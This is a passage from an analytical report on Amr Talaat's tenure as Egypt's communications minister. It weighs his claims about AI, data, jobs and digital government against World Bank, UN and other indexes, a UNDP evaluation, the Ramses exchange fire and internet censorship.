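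His other main example was a tool for the early detection of breast cancer, which he said in December 2025 was in use in hospitals. He had told EnterpriseAM that the Applied Innovation Center also had tools for glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Neither account includes an error rate or a number of patients. Doctors would need to know how many cancers the breast cancer tool misses and how many healthy women it flags for further tests, which its use in hospitals does not establish.

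### The agreement with IBM

In May 2025 the ministry signed a five-year agreement with IBM, Talaat's former employer, to help carry out the second strategy. Talaat attended the signing, according to IBM's announcement. The company was to train young people, officials and technology workers in AI through SkillsBuild, its free online education programme, and to offer an introductory course on quantum computing. It would also share its knowledge of how different industries use AI and help publicise the charter. The ministry was to help find training venues, select the candidates and include IBM in major national technology events.

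Talaat said in the announcement that the agreement would expand the local talent pool, and that working with global companies gave Egyptian specialists the skills employers would want.

The agreement resembles the university training IBM had offered when Talaat ran its Egyptian business. The announcement mentions no payment, and the courses are free to anyone, so the direct cost to the state was probably small. IBM stood to gain because officials who learn about AI from a supplier's courses are likely to think of that supplier when they buy. As a former IBM manager, Talaat had a particular reason to explain why IBM was the right partner, but his published statement does not. However, he had left IBM seven years earlier, and nothing in the announcement suggests that he gained personally.

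### Data and privacy

The EnterpriseAM interview of 27 November 2025 is the fullest record of Talaat's views on AI in his own words, although the newsletter published edited excerpts. Most other accounts are third-person summaries, some of which read like ministry press releases. They are more reliable on the official position than on his reasoning.

Talaat told the American Chamber of Commerce on 18 December 2025 that "data is the bloodline of AI". According to Business Monthly's summary, he also wanted regulation to balance innovation with privacy. In the EnterpriseAM interview, he compared digital assets to physical ones, said personal data needed protection above all, and described talks with large public and private firms about how they store, transfer and disclose it.

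This went further than his IBM interviews, but the dangers he described were still breaches and careless companies. He again left out the state's use of linked records.

### Jobs

When EnterpriseAM asked whether AI would destroy jobs, Talaat began with a point similar to one he had made at IBM: "Every global company tells us that AI empowers humans, not replaces them." He accepted that some traditional jobs would disappear, but thought that "the need for humans will expand alongside AI", and he called the idea of AI completely taking over exaggerated. That last remark was about work, not human control of AI.

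He cited as evidence Concentrix, an outsourcing company that he said had grown from 28,000 to 40,000 employees despite chatbots and generative AI. One company's growth is weak evidence for such a broad claim. An outsourcing firm can hire in Egypt because work is moving there from more expensive countries, even while AI reduces the total amount of that work. Global companies are also unreliable sources on this question, since many of them sell AI or hope to save on wages by using it.

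Egypt has more at stake than most countries, because outsourcing accounts for about two thirds of its digital exports and call-centre work is among the easier kinds to automate. In the second strategy, the council was less confident than Talaat. It listed harm to the Egyptian workforce as a threat, but also named outsourcing as an industry in which it wanted to promote AI. Talaat offered training as the remedy. At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, he described digital courses to help workers adapt, according to Business Today Egypt's *MCITMin affirms commitment to global AI governance* (2025).

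### Arabic-language AI

Talaat argued for AI in Arabic mainly on the grounds of access. At a conference in Dubai in April 2025, he said that language was one of the main factors in reaching the strategy's 36% target, according to a summary in Alnafezah (2025), an Arabic news site. The state was investing heavily in software for standard Arabic and local dialects, and planned to build it into the Digital Egypt platform.

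Egyptians write official business in standard Arabic but speak a quite different dialect at home, so a system that understands only the written language would serve educated users best. In the second strategy, the council made the related point that language software could help people who cannot read. A spoken service in Egyptian Arabic would remove one barrier to using online-only services.

The summary of the Dubai speech also changes the target slightly, from giving 36% of the public access to AI products, as in the strategy, to enabling 36% of citizens to use AI tools and services. Access is much easier to achieve than use, since anyone with a smartphone arguably has it already.

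### Developing countries and the African Union

In Paris, Talaat called for more global investment in innovation to deal with the high cost of AI infrastructure, and for more AI research in Africa and the Arab region. He wanted regional cooperation through the African Union and the Arab League. Business Today Egypt's account is a summary without direct quotations, and it contains no proposal for how developing countries should help write international rules.

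In the charter, the council argued that international principles on AI are mostly general and non-binding, so each country has to work out its own version, and regional groups should make sure that the needs of their societies count. In 2021, Egypt became the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD's AI principles. That gave it a place in discussions that richer countries had largely shaped, but not an equal role in shaping them.

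Egypt played a part in the African Union's AI strategy, but Egyptian accounts probably overstate it. According to the second national strategy, Egypt chaired the Union's working group on AI, which was to draft a strategy for the continent. The summary of Talaat's Dubai speech credits Egypt with a leading role in developing the strategy.

The African Union's own documents credit more contributors. The *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated May, lists the African Union Commission as coordinator and the working group as one contributor alongside regional economic communities, UN agencies and others. UNESCO gave technical and financial support. The July version, the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), credits the leadership of Amani Abou-Zeid, the Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy. The accounts are compatible if the working group prepared early material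 that the Commission then developed with other bodies. Egypt would then have led one of the groups behind the strategy, while the Commission led the work as a whole.

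## What outside measurement and public scrutiny show

Outside indexes of digital government and technology rank Egypt from 22nd in the world to below 96th. They measure different things, and some depend on governments to report on themselves. Egypt improved on most of them while Talaat was minister, but its best result comes from the index that relies most on officials' own answers.

### The World Bank's grades

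The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index measures how far governments have gone digital. It averages four scores: core systems (such as payroll and procurement), online services, digital engagement with citizens, and "enablers" (such as laws, strategies and skills). The World Bank uses this average to sort economies into four groups, from A (at least 0.75 out of 1) to D (below 0.25).

Talaat's official biography, carried by The Egyptian Gazette, credits him with raising Egypt's grade from C in 2018 to B in 2020 and A in 2022. The C cannot be a published grade from the World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index*, because the first edition (2021) gave results for 2020, and the Bank launched the initiative behind it only in 2019. The biography does not explain where the 2018 grade came from.

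The other two grades match the reported scores. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt jumps 47 places in World Bank’s Digital Government Index* gives scores of 0.649 for 2020, a B, and 0.751 for 2022, an A by a thousandth of a point. Ahram Online's *Egypt advances 47 places in World Bank’s GovTech Maturity Index* (2025) puts the same 2022 score in group B, apparently by mistake.

The 2022 promotion was still narrow. The index has 48 indicators, and if they all carried similar weight within their groups, changing a single "yes" to "no" would have put Egypt back in B. The method had also changed. The Bank's staff collected the 2020 data remotely, while officials in 135 economies submitted their own in 2022, according to Dener (2022), in *GovTech Maturity Index (GTMI) 2022 Update*. Part of Egypt's gain could reflect officials' knowledge of systems that an outsider cannot find on a website, or their interest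 in a good score.

Egypt's 2025 score was much higher, at 0.911. It had risen by 0.160 in three years, while the world average rose by 0.037. Egypt improved in all four areas, most of all in citizen engagement, which rose from 0.626 to 0.896. It is one of only eight lower-middle-income economies, out of 49, that the World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) places in group A.

The cabinet announced this as 22nd place in the world, up from 69th. The World Bank describes the index as an overview that helps governments design digital projects, and does not present it as a ranking.

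Egypt was among the 158 economies that completed the 2025 survey. According to the World Bank, the survey supplies 43 of the 48 indicators, and the other five come from UN and International Telecommunication Union (ITU) indexes. So about nine tenths of the indicators behind Egypt's score rely on answers from Egyptian officials. But the Bank set aside two months to validate the answers in 2022, so governments could not simply set their own scores.

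A larger weakness is that most of the questions are about whether something exists. The Bank asks, for example, whether a country has an online services portal, a data protection law and a data protection authority. Egypt passed its data protection law five years before it issued the regulations needed to apply it. When the Bank asked governments how much people used their systems, only a few could provide strong evidence. Egypt's score of 0.911 is good evidence that the state built a great deal under Talaat, but it is a poor measure of how well citizens are served.

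### The UN's lower ranking

The United Nations' E-Government Development Index measures some of the same things, but its results are much less favorable to Egypt. It is the average of three scores, for online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital (mainly education) (UN DESA, 2024). Trained volunteers review government websites, and discrepancies in their findings are dealt with later. Governments also complete a questionnaire, but the online services score relies less on what they report than the World Bank's does.

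The United Nations gives these results for Egypt:

| Edition | World rank | Overall score | Online services | Telecommunications | Human capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 114 | 0.488 | 0.535 | 0.322 | 0.607 |
| 2020 | 111 | 0.553 | 0.571 | 0.468 | 0.619 |
| 2022 | 103 | 0.590 | 0.573 | 0.558 | 0.638 |
| 2024 | 95 | 0.670 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.615 |

Egypt climbed 19 places in six years. About two thirds of the increase in its score came from telecommunications and most of the rest from online services, while the human capital score barely changed. By this measure, Talaat's ministry achieved more with networks than with services. The online services score hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, then rose sharply in the first edition after the formal inauguration of the Digital Egypt platform.

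The climb followed an earlier decline, from 79th in 2008 and 80th in 2014 to 108th in 2016. Egypt's rank for e-participation, which covers online consultation with citizens, improved from 109th in 2018 to 74th in 2024, but it had been 15th in 2012.

The UN published its 2026 survey on 19 November 2026, nine months after Talaat left office. Egypt almost certainly fell in its ranking. La Presse de Tunisie's *Gouvernement numérique* (2026) reports that Tunisia came 96th and fourth in Africa, behind South Africa, Morocco and Mauritius. Egypt, which the UN counts as an African country, must therefore be 97th or lower. The newspaper wrongly says that Tunisia gained 21 places; MEA Tech Watch's *Six African Nations Among Top 100 in 2024 E-Government Development Index* (2024) lists it at 87th in the previous edition. But that error concerns Tunisia's old rank, and the new ranks the newspaper gives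 are consistent with one another.

Egypt's services could have improved even though its rank fell, because other countries were improving too. The average score rose by 4.6% worldwide and by 10.5% in Africa between the two editions, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). The survey's data probably date mostly from Talaat's last year or so in office, so the result belongs largely to his record rather than his successor's.

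The World Bank and UN results also overlap, and governments that cite both are partly counting the same thing twice. The Bank's index includes all three UN scores and the UN's e-participation score, so a good UN result slightly raises the World Bank one.

### The 46 places in AI readiness

In his December 2025 speech, Talaat said that Egypt had risen 46 places on the global AI readiness index following its first national AI strategy, Business Monthly reported. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, produces the index, which rates how well prepared governments are to adopt AI and manage its risks. Egypt ranked 65th in 2024 and 51st of 195 countries in 2025, according to iAfrica.

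Egypt rose 46 places in the Oxford Insights ranking, from 111th in 2019 to 65th, but the strategy does not explain the rise. Egypt had already reached 56th in the 2020 edition, and President El-Sisi did not launch the strategy until 2021. The national AI council, set up in November 2019, may have helped, and so may changes that Oxford Insights made to its method in 2020. Egypt slipped back a little in the first years of the strategy.

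Egypt's 14-place rise in 2025 came from a gain of only 1.9 points, from 55.6 to 57.5, which suggests that many countries have similar scores. Egypt, like the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia, received a perfect 100 for policy capacity, which covers a government's ability to design and carry out AI policies in line with a national vision. Given its overall score, Egypt must have done far worse in other parts of the index.

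### Internet speed, prices and access

According to Talaat's official biography, Egypt has had the fastest internet in Africa since 2021, after years in 40th place. The supporting figures come from Ookla, the American company behind the Speedtest website, not from the ministry. In Ookla's data, the median download speed on fixed lines rose from about 6.5 megabits per second in 2019 to 46 in 2022. Ookla calculates the median from tests that users run themselves, so it covers only people who have a fixed connection and chose to test it, but a sevenfold rise is too large to be explained by who ran the tests. This is probably the best-documented improvement of Talaat's years in office.

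Other measures of infrastructure give similar results. The 2025 Network Readiness Index, which compares how countries use digital technology, ranks Egypt 16th for international bandwidth and 31st for fibre connections. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, named Egypt among several Arab countries with "strong advances" in its 2026 index, though its statement praised nearly every country in the region.

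Monthly data limits reduce the value of the extra speed, and Egyptian users have complained about them for years. In 2025 the basic home package from Telecom Egypt, the state-controlled operator, included 140 gigabytes a month. At 46 megabits per second, a household could use all of it in less than seven hours of continuous downloading. A faster line still helps with video calls and large files, but it doesn't let a family watch more television online.

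Talaat also said in December 2025 that Egypt's internet prices were among the lowest in Africa. The Network Readiness Index partly supports this, ranking Egypt 44th in the world for mobile tariffs, well above its overall position. But Egypt ranks only 104th for handset prices, and a low tariff is little help to someone who cannot afford a phone. The privacy software company Surfshark ranks Egypt 82nd of 121 countries on affordability, measured by the working time needed to pay for a connection. Prices that are low in dollars can still be high for Egyptian households, especially after the fall in the pound.

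About 74.6% of Egyptians were online in 2024, according to World Bank data republished by World Report Now. That is close to the world average, but roughly 30 million people were offline.

Egypt ranks 88th overall in the Network Readiness Index, and its score is well below the level expected for its income. Its weaker results include 99th for inclusion and 100th for regulation. *Unlocking digital potential* (2023), a UN Development Programme article about its work with the ministry, put Egypt at 73rd of 131 economies in an earlier edition. Egypt therefore appears to have fallen about 15 places on this index while rising on the World Bank's.

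### The UNDP evaluation

Country rankings cannot show whether a particular programme worked. *Thematic Evaluation on Digital Transformation Programs under UNDP-MCIT Strategic Partnership* (Kholief, 2024) comes closest to an outside test of the ministry's programmes. It covers six projects that UNDP ran with the ministry and its agencies. The projects include the Applied Innovation Center, NTRA's work on networks and the Information Technology Institute, which trains graduates. Kholief used interviews, focus groups, surveys and the projects' own data to judge their relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, sustainability and impact.

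UNDP commissioned the evaluation of its own partnership, so its praise deserves some caution. Kholief concluded that the projects matched national priorities and made solid contributions to training, entrepreneurship and health care. One project set up 81 telemedicine sites, which provided over 96,000 consultations, or nearly 1,200 per site.

The criticisms are more informative, because neither UNDP nor the ministry had much reason to want them:

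- Most projects depended heavily on government money, which put their future at risk.
- Administrative delays, technical problems and shortages of resources limited how many people they reached.
- Rural people and those with limited internet access were still underserved.
- The projects did not track their combined impact well. A start-up might receive help from one project and then disappear from view when it moved to another.

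The evaluation's job figures illustrate the last problem. In one place, Kholief credits the ministry's Technology Innovation and Entrepreneurship Center with supporting 2,432 start-ups and creating nearly 76,000 jobs. In another, he says the center has supported "over 488" start-ups, which led to more than 75,000 jobs. The first claim implies about 31 jobs per start-up, which would be impressive, and the second implies more than 150, which is hard to believe. UNDP had put the center's total at more than 30,000 jobs 14 months earlier. The evaluation takes its job figures from the center's own monitoring report, so they do not independently confirm the official account.

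Kholief recommended better measurement of jobs, skills and start-up performance, and central management of the data.

### The Ramses exchange fire

On 7 July 2025 a fire broke out in the Ramses telephone exchange, a Telecom Egypt building in central Cairo that carried much of the country's telecom traffic. The fire killed four of the company's employees and injured more than 20 people. Phone and internet connections failed across Cairo and beyond, card payments and cash machines stopped working in many places, and some flights were delayed. The Egyptian Exchange suspended trading the next day.

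Talaat said that services would return gradually within about 24 hours as engineers moved traffic to other exchanges, and that the network did not depend on Ramses alone. The recovery partly supports him, since most services came back while the building was still out of action. But a backup route that takes engineers a day or more to bring into use is little help to a bank or a hospital. Members of parliament demanded explanations from the government, and their main question, why a fire in one building could interrupt so much, was fair.

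The ministry had put a good deal of effort into protecting international data traffic from damage to submarine cables. Talaat said in his December 2025 speech that 21 international submarine cables passed through Egypt and carried more than 90% of data traffic between East and West. Egypt had diversified the places in southern Europe where its cables come ashore and, according to his official biography, increased its own landing stations from seven to ten. These measures do not keep customers in Cairo connected when the exchange serving them catches fire.

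### Blocking, surveillance and openness

The technology rankings above all give little weight to online censorship or surveillance. Freedom House, a research group in Washington, rated Egypt's internet "not free" in every annual report it published during Talaat's term.

Large-scale blocking of news sites began in May 2017, a year before he took office, and hundreds of sites remained inaccessible while he was minister. Several bodies share responsibility for blocking and surveillance:

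- Prosecutors and other investigating authorities can order a site blocked under the 2018 cybercrime law, subject to review by a court.
- The Supreme Council for Media Regulation can block news sites and large personal accounts under a separate law from the same year.
- NTRA passes blocking orders on to internet providers.
- The security agencies can obtain users' data, which the cybercrime law requires providers to keep for 180 days.

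The communications ministry is not on this list, and there is no public evidence that Talaat ordered any site blocked. But as communications minister he chaired the board of NTRA, which helped to carry out the orders. His role as chair also meant that the regulator was not independent of the government. ITU's *Egypt’s digital transformation and collaborative regulation*, a case study of how Egyptian agencies work together, covers "enhanced regulatory independence", wider consultation and reporting on progress in its discussion of how mature the country's regulation is.

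Egypt's weakest result is for openness. The World Justice Project, which surveys residents and legal experts, ranked Egypt last of 143 countries for open government in 2026 (Saher, 2026, *Egypt ranks last worldwide on government openness in rule-of-law index*). Parliament's oversight of the government also received one of the lowest scores in the world. Talaat was responsible for only a small part of this, as most of the causes lie well outside his ministry.

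The result is still hard to reconcile with Egypt's score of 0.896 for citizen engagement in the World Bank's index. The two probably differ because the Bank asks officials whether the government has an open data portal and channels for feedback, while the World Justice Project asks people whether they can actually get information and have a complaint dealt with.
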